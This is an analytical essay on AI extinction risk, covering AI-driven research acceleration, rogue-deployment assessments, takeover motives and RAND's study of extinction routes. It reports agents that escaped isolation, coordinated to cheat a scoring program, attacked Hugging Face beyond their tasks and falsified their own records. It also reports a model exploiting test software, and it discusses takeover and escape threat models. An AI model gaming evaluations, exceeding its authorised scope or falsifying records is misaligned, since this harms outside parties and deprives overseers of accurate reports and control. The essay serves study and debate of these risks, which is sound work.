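Capability could grow much faster if AI systems did the research that improves them. In the 1960s, I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than people could design a still better one, which would then do the same. He called this an "intelligence explosion", and researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say its early stages are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering.

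METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at this. METR's staff worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers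 gave 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It was much less sure how much of the acceleration came from AI, but guessed about 80 percent. At that share, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Readers cannot properly check the main conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

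The developers' own judgements are similar but more guarded. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and noted METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid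 Slowdown Calls*, 2026). OpenAI likewise describes people as "still central" to its research.

Whether any of this is the beginning of an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop and that each generation makes research twice as fast. The next generations take 6 months, then 3, then 1.5, and the total never exceeds 24 months, however many generations there are. But if each generation is also twice as hard to improve on, every one takes 12 months and development doesn't speed up. A doubling of speed at one company is consistent with either outcome. METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and said it was not confident.

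### Do the sceptics' claims still hold?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Rendall and colleagues think his paper may be among the strongest arguments against the idea. METR's figures don't refute Thorstad, because he disputes that growth would continue through many rounds, and METR measured about a year of faster progress.

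Luuk gives a simple model of one possible limit. A researcher chooses which hypothesis to test next from a pool in which a fraction r are productive. With probability β, which stands for intelligence, the researcher picks the best one, and otherwise picks at random. The chance of a productive choice is therefore

π = β + (1 − β) × r

When productive hypotheses are very rare, r is close to zero and π is close to β, so a researcher with a β of 0.9 makes progress at most nine times as fast as one with a β of 0.1. When productive hypotheses are common, random choice works nearly as well and the advantage shrinks. In this model, intelligence doesn't shorten each test. In the simulations, a researcher who always chose well needed 902 units of time to make every available discovery in a physical domain, where tests were slow, and 9.4 units in a digital one.

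The model assumes much of what someone who expects an intelligence explosion would dispute. A clever researcher might design a test that settles a hundred hypotheses at once, or find a faster substitute for a slow experiment. Much AI research is also digital, and Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker there. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to the step from a superintelligence to new physical technology than to the step from today's models to better ones.

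In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi, a management scholar in Tunis, argued that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment, all of which the case for extinction requires. He concluded that talk of existential risk mainly distracts people from surveillance and the concentration of economic power. A year later, some of his three claims have held up better than others.

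The first claim still holds in its strict form, since no AI system is known to have redesigned itself through many generations without people. El Louadi also wrote that people had conceived every major architectural advance, and the accounts of OpenAI's staff largely support this. In a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, though one researcher said an agent had suggested important ones.

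El Louadi's reasons have held up less well. He argued that progress was smooth, with no acceleration, and came from developers using ever more computing power. But METR found an acceleration at Anthropic that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain. El Louadi also noted that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6 while spending rose. But scores on such a test can't exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

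He also argued, more generally, that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of one. This argument is weak because Good's hypothesis predicts an explosion only once machines can do much of the research themselves. For most of those sixty years they could do none of it, so both believers and sceptics would have expected no explosion. The period since agents began doing a substantial part of AI research is much more informative, but it is very short.

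Some people who accept the argument infer too much from present systems. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi calculates that a "naive extrapolation" of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he grants that the estimates could be wrong or that researchers could hit bottlenecks. Even a correct extrapolation would support only premise 1 and perhaps premise 4, because developers would have less time to test each model.

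### Agents that exceed their authority

The other premises depend on what AI systems do when people are not directing them. In February and March 2026, METR examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive serious countermeasures. METR expected agents to be able to start substantially more robust deployments within months. The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without anyone outside knowing, so METR depended on their goodwill.

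In July, agents at OpenAI went further than METR had needed to imagine for that exercise. OpenAI was testing several models on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a target program in a specified way. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another, and unintentionally gave some of them impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. Over several days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, much of it about how to cheat the scoring program. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

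The agents divided up the work. One sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. Many recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined anyway. At least one refused because it judged the plan malicious, according to an excerpt in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a forum copy of METR's findings.

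METR's account is based on six days that two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to analyse them. OpenAI could redact the published version. These limitations cast more doubt on the exact numbers than on the main finding, since OpenAI does not dispute that its agents carried out the attack.

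The incident is strong evidence for premise 2 in one respect, because the agents made plans that lasted for days and carried them out together. It also gives limited support to premise 3, because the agents pursued a passing score by means that OpenAI had not authorised, which makes them misaligned in the ordinary sense. But that aim is narrow and ends with the test, whereas a takeover argument needs aims that give a system a lasting reason to gain power over people. For premise 4, the incident shows that isolation failed and that the agents did harm outside the company before anyone stopped them. It does not show that people are unable to correct such a failure, because people noticed this one and investigated it.

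The 700 attackers were copies of a small number of models and had read one another's messages, so whatever made one of them join probably made others join too. The incident is therefore weaker evidence of how common such behaviour is than 700 independent cases would be. The shared causes are also a reason to worry about safeguards, because developers who run thousands of copies of one model cannot expect the copies to fail independently.

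El Louadi's second claim, that models are "devoid of the properties" that would make the catastrophic scenarios plausible, is now hard to defend as he stated it. He cited their habit of flattering users as a sign of excessive deference. But in July, hundreds of agents formed a picture of how OpenAI would assess them and made long plans to defeat the assessment. This behaviour was strategic, though narrow in scope. Carlsmith's version of strategic awareness requires a system to understand what it would gain from power over people, and the agents' interest in a scoring program doesn't show that they understood this.

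His third claim, that nobody has observed lethal misalignment, still holds. When an agent exceeds its authorised scope, people have reason to doubt its aims and safeguards, but no reason to think that it would or could kill anyone.

### Would people be able to correct a later failure?

One of the investigators takes a darker view of the same facts, calling the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get" in the subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The reasoning behind such warnings is that people can learn from a failure only if they notice it and still have the power to respond. On this view, early failures matter less for the damage they do than for what people can learn from them while correction is still possible.

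The agents tried to falsify records that the investigators needed, and some succeeded on a small scale. If later agents were better at it, people might learn of an incident only from its effects, or misunderstand its cause. The investigators already needed AI systems to read the transcripts, so in a similar incident among more capable agents, they would be relying on tools that might have the same fault. Faster research would also leave less time to repair faults. If developers need six months to understand and repair a fault, and capabilities advance at twice the old rate, capabilities will have advanced by what used to be a year's progress before the repair is ready.

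There is also evidence on the other side, since the incident prompted a response from OpenAI. The company reports that the effort its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, with significantly faster growth after July. More effort does not guarantee a fix, though. In November thezvi complained, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that OpenAI's newest model still tended to pursue what an automated grader would reward instead of what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression of a model in ordinary use, which is much weaker evidence than METR's transcripts.

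Better investigations could settle part of the disagreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants outsiders to establish after such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the planned remedies address its cause, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Premise 4 would look less likely if developers could trace the July attack to a few flawed training runs and remove the tendency behind it. If the tendency returned in each new model despite their repairs, premises 4 and 5 would both look more likely.

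## Why would an AI that had taken over kill everyone?

A takeover would give AI systems the opportunity to kill everyone, but premise 6 also requires them to have a reason. Killing people might help the systems gain power or remove a threat to it afterwards. Their industry might make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect. They might also have goals specifically about people that lead them to kill. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) estimates how likely each of these is to cause extinction, and readers dispute his reasoning at length in the comments on a forum copy.

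### Killing to win power or keep it

An AI only slightly stronger than humanity would have good reason to fear people, who might launch missiles, sabotage its machines or build a competing AI. Killing them would prevent this and make the rest of its plan easier to carry out. One reader of the notes therefore considers killing during the takeover by far the most plausible route to extinction or near-extinction.

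Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that had taken over would still have a reason to kill everyone, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than protecting all of the AI's infrastructure against whatever people built next.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagrees, at least for a very powerful AI. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion. Another participant in the debate imagines several superintelligent guards for every person, who would also run the places where people lived, and argues that even this would take few resources. Christiano worries more about weak AI systems, which might carry out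 threats to make people back down, or might have no way to be sure that people were harmless except by killing them.

Greenblatt was partly persuaded by a comparison with human coups, which usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Critics reply that a coup leader wants a population to rule and trading partners who will not impose sanctions, but an AI may need neither. Greenblatt answers that mass killing could also hurt an AI's chances. Early in a takeover, it would provoke a stronger response, while an AI that kept quiet could keep its human allies and continue to gain influence. By the end, the AI might be so secure that killing people would gain it almost nothing.

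He also asks how much an AI would gain by killing 90 percent of people instead of 30 percent. The same question applies to killing the last few survivors, which extinction would require. An AI that killed to break organised resistance could stop once it had destroyed the armies, governments and laboratories. It would have a reason to hunt down scattered survivors only if it thought they or their descendants might threaten it again.

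A more powerful AI would be better able to kill everyone, but it would have less reason to do so out of fear, because survivors would pose less of a threat to it. These two effects on the risk of extinction partly offset each other, unless some weapon would let even a fairly weak AI kill everyone.

### Growth that makes the Earth uninhabitable

Yudkowsky and Soares expect most of the danger to come from the AI's use of resources. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they say the most likely outcome is that the AI consumes the Earth in pursuit of some other end. They do not claim to be certain, and they compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, though a doctor might conceivably save the friend.

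Soares argues that an AI truly indifferent to people and all other sentient life could kill everyone in its pursuit of energy. Living things contain energy that the AI could use to work a little faster. The sun contains far more, and if the AI surrounded it with collectors (a "Dyson sphere"), the Earth would freeze. The AI could use both sources, so it would leave living things alone only if collecting their energy took more resources than the energy was worth.

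Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of living matter gives a one-time gain of about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. Christiano calls the energy in living things a rounding error and thinks climate damage from rapid industrial growth is a much more plausible cause of human deaths.

An AI could kill everyone without wanting to, if its industry kept growing until waste heat made the Earth too hot to live on. People now use about 18 trillion watts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. By a rough calculation, if an AI economy on Earth started at today's power use and doubled it every year, its waste heat would equal the absorbed sunlight after about 13 years. The planet would then have to radiate twice as much power. Since radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature,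 the absolute temperature would rise by about 19 percent, taking the average from 15 degrees Celsius to about 69.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky responds to the argument that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth. Seen from the sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so an AI that collected all the sun's energy would lose that fraction of it by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault will not necessarily give a stranger $77 just because he is rich.

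Humanity might hope to trade for the sunlight instead. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that a country can gain by trading with another that is worse at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries still have 30 hot dogs and 30 buns but work only 25 and 45 hours.

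The law of comparative advantage compares trade only with no trade, not with taking the other side's land. An AI could let people keep their sunlight and buy what they produced with it, or it could use the sunlight itself. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people made better use of it than the AI could, by the AI's standards. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was often worth less than their hay.

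Even a very weak party may have something to sell. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* estimates that an ant colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about five dollars a day, probably less than a human cleaner would charge. Soares replies that a sufficiently capable AI would gain more by taking people apart and building a better trading partner from the same matter.

The argument also depends on some AI wanting all the sunlight it can get. Yudkowsky expects this because companies train AI on harder and harder problems, which rewards persistence, and would replace an easygoing system with a more profitable one. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which faced a hacking test whose target had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test software, used it to start the target, and made it output the answer.

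The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed the same persistence on a much larger scale. But in both cases people had given the systems their task, and a system might persist at a task without wanting unlimited energy. Yudkowsky replies that an AI with many aims would probably have at least one that it could always serve slightly better by using more energy.

He says that the comparison with Arnault refutes only one claim, that the size of the solar system would protect people from an AI that did not care about them. Arnault could easily spend 77 dollars on something he wanted, and an AI that wanted people alive could easily keep them alive. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

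### Would slight concern be enough?

Christiano's reply to Soares starts from how little an AI would lose by sparing people. He estimates that by killing them it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Sparing them would mainly delay the AI, which would have to develop more slowly to keep the Earth habitable. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the resources an AI could ever reach shrink steadily to nothing over ten billion years, as distant galaxies move out of range. The AI would then lose one part in ten billion of those resources from a year's delay, and about one part in 120 billion from a month's.

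Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humanity's kindness exceeds one part in a million by this measure. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about 100 dollars, and he points out that people would give far more than that to many causes, including protecting the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Humans are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, so he finds it strange to be confident that an AI's kindness would be below one part in a trillion. Developers also train AI systems on human writing and reward them for behaving kindly.

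Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent. But he considers complete indifference a less likely cause than war between AI systems, weak systems that kill to win, or aims that happen to conflict with human survival.

A reader of the notes doubts that slight concern for people would lead an AI to give up any resources. Someone who values a peach at 5 dollars and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a world with people to the same world without them, but prefer an extra galaxy to keeping people alive. A billionth of its resources could be a galaxy with a hundred billion suns.

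Greenblatt accepts that some preferences work this way, but the concern he has in mind would make an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources, however much that billionth would buy. He thinks people often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. His critics answer that this may be peculiar to human minds, and that a more capable AI would compare each use of a galaxy with the best alternative.

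Yudkowsky and Soares's main reply to the suggestion that an AI might care a little about humans is that it would have to care in the right way, which *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* calls "a narrow target". They accept that humans care slightly about almost anything. They expect that some reader of their book's parable about aliens who care about the number of stones in a nest will probably bring forty-one stones home to prove the point. But they doubt that an AI would come to care about a concept just because its training data mention it.

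Soares has also described how an AI's slight concern for people might go wrong. It might grant people's wishes literally, and only the most careful people would wish for something that left them alive and well. It might care about something that resembles humanity, and replace people with a version it liked better. People who preserve nature often reshape it to suit their own tastes, and Soares expects an AI to do the same to people.

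Christiano thinks this makes ordinary consideration seem much rarer than it is. If people tried to help a weaker species and its members objected that the help was as bad as murder, most people would try something else, without needing a complete theory of what was good for the species. Soares began the exchange expecting that people would simply die, though he was unsure whether to put his confidence above 90 percent. Christiano's replies moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep people alive and change them in ways it preferred, and he said he was not sure where he would end up.

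A stronger motive can also outweigh slight kindness. One critic accepts that people spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal welfare, but points out that they spend far more on raising animals to eat. And if training can give an AI a slight wish to keep people alive, it can also give the AI a slight wish to do something to the Earth that kills them, such as filling the planet with another kind of intelligent life.

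Greenblatt thinks it is possible but unlikely that an AI would have a stronger wish to kill people or change them beyond recognition. An AI might develop strong preferences about people because they feature so prominently in its training. But he expects that an AI that reflected on its aims would probably end up caring about something less specific than the condition of the people now alive.

Current systems provide little evidence about this disagreement. One agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that some concern for others can influence what a current model does. Nobody knows whether a system able to take over the world would still have such concern, or what it would count as helping.

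### Payment from other powers

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if someone else gave it something in return. As it spread through space, it might meet aliens who cared about other species and would give it resources in exchange for living humans. A stranger proposal is acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. For example, a distant civilisation might use some of its resources as the AI would want, because it predicts that AIs of this kind spare their makers in return.

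Christiano mentions a version that uses simulations. A civilisation that controlled its own AI could run simulated AIs that falsely believed they had taken over, and reward the ones that treated their makers kindly. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation might spare people just in case, because that would take so few of its resources.

These possibilities account for much of Greenblatt's optimism. In the discussion, he tentatively attributed 60 percent of the chance of slight concern to trade and 40 percent to the AI's own concern. Later he gave about a 35 percent chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. He gave about a 75 percent chance that trade would give it sufficient reason to do so, provided that the AI cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for some other outcome.

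Soares asks why anyone would pay for humans rather than the many other things they might want, such as giant gold obelisks. Another critic argues that an AI would do better to store scans of human brains than to keep people alive, because it could sell the scans to the widest range of buyers, including the merely curious. Greenblatt agrees that the people would be dead if nobody ever ran the scans.

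A reader who commented on the original notes sees only about a 1 percent chance of rescue by humans in other branches of the universe who kept control of their AI. He argues that if people fail here, they probably fail in nearly all branches, and the few survivors would have little to offer. He puts the chance of rescue through trade with aliens at 5 to 10 percent. Nobody has evidence about whether such trading partners exist or what they would want, so this part of an estimate is the hardest to test.

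### Greenblatt's estimate

If AI systems take over, Greenblatt estimates a 25 percent chance of human extinction and expects about 50 percent of the people alive at the time to die. He does not count it as a takeover if the systems gain their power by paying people or trading with them and largely keep their side of the bargain. He calls his post "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

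For industrial growth, he starts with an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, whether from its own concern or from trade. He then allows a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough:

0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

People would therefore survive the AI's industrial growth in roughly 70 percent of takeovers. He raises this figure because there is perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AI cares about people much more than slightly, and because some AIs might not want rapid growth. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. In the other 10 percent, some people survive, perhaps in shelters the AI built for them before it ruined the environment.

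| Cause of death | Chance of extinction, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% |
| Aims that concern people directly | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| Total | about 25% |

The 5 percent for the takeover applies only if growth does not cause extinction, so the exact total is slightly lower, but the inputs are too rough for this to matter.

Greenblatt estimates that about 25 percent of AI takeovers would end in human extinction, and that the other 75 percent would kill about 35 percent of people on average. Extinction therefore contributes 25 percentage points to expected deaths and the other takeovers about 26, for a total of roughly 50 percent of humanity. This is an average over very different futures, and doesn't mean that he expects any particular takeover to kill half of humanity.

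His definitions also affect the result. He counts humanity as extinct if the takeover causes every human to be dead within 300 years. People count as dead if the AI changes them into extremely different people without their informed consent, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of it. They don't count as dead if they agree to have their brains scanned and run as software. So humanity could be extinct by his definition while the world was full of living, rewired people. It could also survive by his definition with no living human beings left, if everyone had chosen to become software.

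Greenblatt's estimate of a quarter can replace the invented fractions in the earlier calculation from Carlsmith's figures. Multiplying it by Carlsmith's 5.4 percent chance of disempowerment gives about a 1.4 percent chance of extinction. This may be too high, because Carlsmith includes systems that gain power mainly by selling useful goods and services, and Greenblatt excludes such systems if they keep their bargains.

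In the discussion, after further thought, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity to about 35 percent, and his estimate of the chance that it causes something like extinction to about 25 percent. He attributed much of the change to uncertainty about what counts as extinction. If his other two figures stayed the same, the total would rise to about a third.

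### The assumptions that decide the result

Greenblatt's estimate depends most on whether the AI has any motive to spare people. The reader who doubted rescue by other branches could not put the chance of even slight concern above 10 to 15 percent. Putting 10 percent in place of Greenblatt's 85 gives

0.10 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.08

Industrial growth would then kill most or all people in up to 92 percent of takeovers, minus the share in which the AI did not want rapid growth. Changing this one guess moves the estimate most of the way from Greenblatt's view to that of Yudkowsky and Soares.

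How much an AI must care about people to spare them depends partly on its patience. A patient AI loses almost nothing from a month's delay, because it values resources in the distant future nearly as much as resources now. If a month's delay reduced their value to the AI by much more than one part in a million, caring slightly might not be enough. Greenblatt thinks impatient AIs are also less likely to take over, because much of the value they saw in winning might be gone before they finished, and because they would be readier to make deals with people.

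Competition between AI systems could mean that an AI has to give up much more to spare people. If several were racing to claim resources, getting ahead by a few days might win one of them a much larger share, even though it hardly changed the total. An AI that slowed down to spare people could lose almost everything to its rivals. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. The AIs could avoid it by agreeing to share the loss, but they would have to trust each other or have some way to enforce the agreement.

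A long competition among AIs might also remove their concern for people. As AI systems built new ones, those best at seizing resources would multiply, and a slight wish to help people would be easy to lose. A patient AI might keep that wish by competing as hard as it could at first and acting on its other values once it was secure, though by then people might be dead. Soares doubts there would be a long struggle, because he expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, human survival depends less on whether AIs can cooperate than on whether that one AI cares about people.

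An AI might also care slightly about people and still do nothing about it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would take little effort. He thinks it unlikely, though plausible, that an AI would fail in the same way.

If people can still threaten the AI, its slight concern for them does very little to protect them. Accepting even a 1 percent greater chance of losing power is a far bigger sacrifice for the AI than giving up a billionth of its resources, so it would have to care about people a great deal to take that chance.

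### Levin's two peaks

In 2026 the researcher John Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt that AI would probably kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone. He thinks people would fight desperately if the AI's industry were about to kill them, for example by boiling the oceans. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. For billions to die as a side effect while others survived, the AI would have to care enough about people to avoid killing them while it took power, yet still be willing to kill them afterwards.

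This objection is weaker if the AI avoids killing during the takeover because secrecy and human allies help it win. It could then hold back without caring about people, and once it had all the power, they could not effectively fight back.

Levin also argues that societies limit their losses until their defences fail, and then lose far more. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they are overwhelmed, and an army may protect civilians from genocide until the enemy defeats it. He expects the same of a war with a superintelligence, in which people would depend on armies, hospitals, power grids and factories. He also draws a comparison with plane crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles kills about half the passengers. Similarly, he thinks few combinations of an AI's abilities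 and intentions would kill about half of humanity.

The comparison with plane crashes supports two peaks only if a takeover, like a crash, affects everyone in nearly the same way. But people live under many governments and in very different places. An AI could also decide how many to spare, for example by building a limited number of shelters.

Levin's last reason is that AI may not weigh gains and losses as carefully as Greenblatt supposes. He says that when present systems have defied people, they have often lapsed into a delusional or malicious persona. A more powerful system in that state might try to kill everyone even if the attempt did it great harm and put it at great risk, so people would not be safe just because sparing them would take few resources.

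Without assuming a takeover, he gives a combined 29 percent chance that everyone dies or that only a tiny fraction survives in zoo-like captivity, an 8 percent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89 percent of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50 percent.

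Levin does not explain how he calculated the 89 percent, but it matches a simple reading of his other figures. Suppose that takeovers make up the whole of the 29 and 8 percent groups and none of the 63 percent group, and that half of humanity dies on average in the 8 percent group. Expected deaths given a takeover are then

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 = 0.89

On this reading, his lower peak consists of futures without a takeover. If a takeover happens, it has a 78 percent chance (29 out of 37) of leaving nobody alive or only a few captives, and no takeover kills fewer than 1 percent of people. But Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself might kill almost no one.

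## Could an AI kill every human being?

An AI with a reason to kill everyone would also need the means. Premises 7 and 8 of the extinction argument require it to reach every person, including people in remote or protected places, and to finish before anyone stops it. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) examined whether this is possible.

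Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, summarises it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". A single convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis. They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to kill them all with any tools it might have.

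The researchers set aside whether an AI would try to kill people and asked only whether it could succeed. Success meant human extinction, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society didn't count. They then examined how an AI might exploit three threats that people commonly regard as existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

### Nuclear war, disease and deliberate warming

The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. An AI would first have to cause them to be used. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports RAND's view that this isn't possible "at present", because command systems have strict safeguards. That could change if governments involved AI models in launch decisions, or if an AI gained unauthorised access to those systems.

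Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's nuclear warheads, of which there are more than 12,000. People are too numerous and too spread out to target directly, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Most deaths would probably come from famine, because smoke would block sunlight for years and crops would fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one model in which a war between Russia and the United States kills over 5 billion people and leaves about 3 billion alive, and another that predicts much less smoke.

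ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave the world much less able to respond to other threats. However, Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports a Lancet study that names nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as extinction threats this century, though unlikely ones.

Vermeer's team took disease more seriously. Natural epidemics have never come close to killing everyone. By one estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed 90 percent of the indigenous population, and he knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. But the team thought that engineered disease could probably be far more lethal than any natural disease, and that AI could help it spread worldwide. The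 main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the researchers could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, but said they "cannot rule out the possibility".

The most surprising result was that someone could make the whole planet too hot for people by deliberately releasing enough of certain industrial gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it also says it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing it. Vermeer does not think ordinary warming would kill everyone, even if AI sped it up, because people could move to cooler places, as far as the poles if necessary.

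The hypothesis therefore stands mainly because it includes the word "conclusively". The team found a physical process that could kill everyone, but did not show that an AI could carry it out against human opposition.

An attacker might also use several methods at once, so that no single method would have to be so lethal. The RAND report says a capable adversary might well do this. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that disasters may trigger or worsen one another, but still considers total extinction "a very high bar" for several of these threats together.

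### Why the last survivors are the hardest to kill

A disease needs contact between people, so it spreads more slowly as they die or keep apart. The survivors are also more likely than those who died to have lived far from others, isolated themselves early or been resistant, so whatever killed the first 99 percent will usually work less well on the rest.

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Four thousand people would be one in two million of those now alive. If a disaster left 800,000 survivors, something else would then have to kill 99.5 percent of them just to reduce their number to 4,000.

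Research on other species gives this figure some support. A minimum viable population is the smallest population likely to persist for a given period. Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007) reviewed thirty years of estimates in *Minimum viable population size* and found a median of about 4,200 individuals across 212 species. Any one species may need far more or far fewer than the median, and people can do things other animals cannot, such as storing food for years or arranging marriages between distant groups.

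Much smaller human groups have sometimes lasted. Fewer than thirty people settled Pitcairn Island in 1790, and by 1856 the community had grown to almost 200. But this is a single success, and groups that died out are less likely to have left records. The figure of a few thousand is best treated as a rough guide. Whether the survivors can find one another also matters, since 4,000 people scattered across five continents in groups of ten would not form one breeding population.

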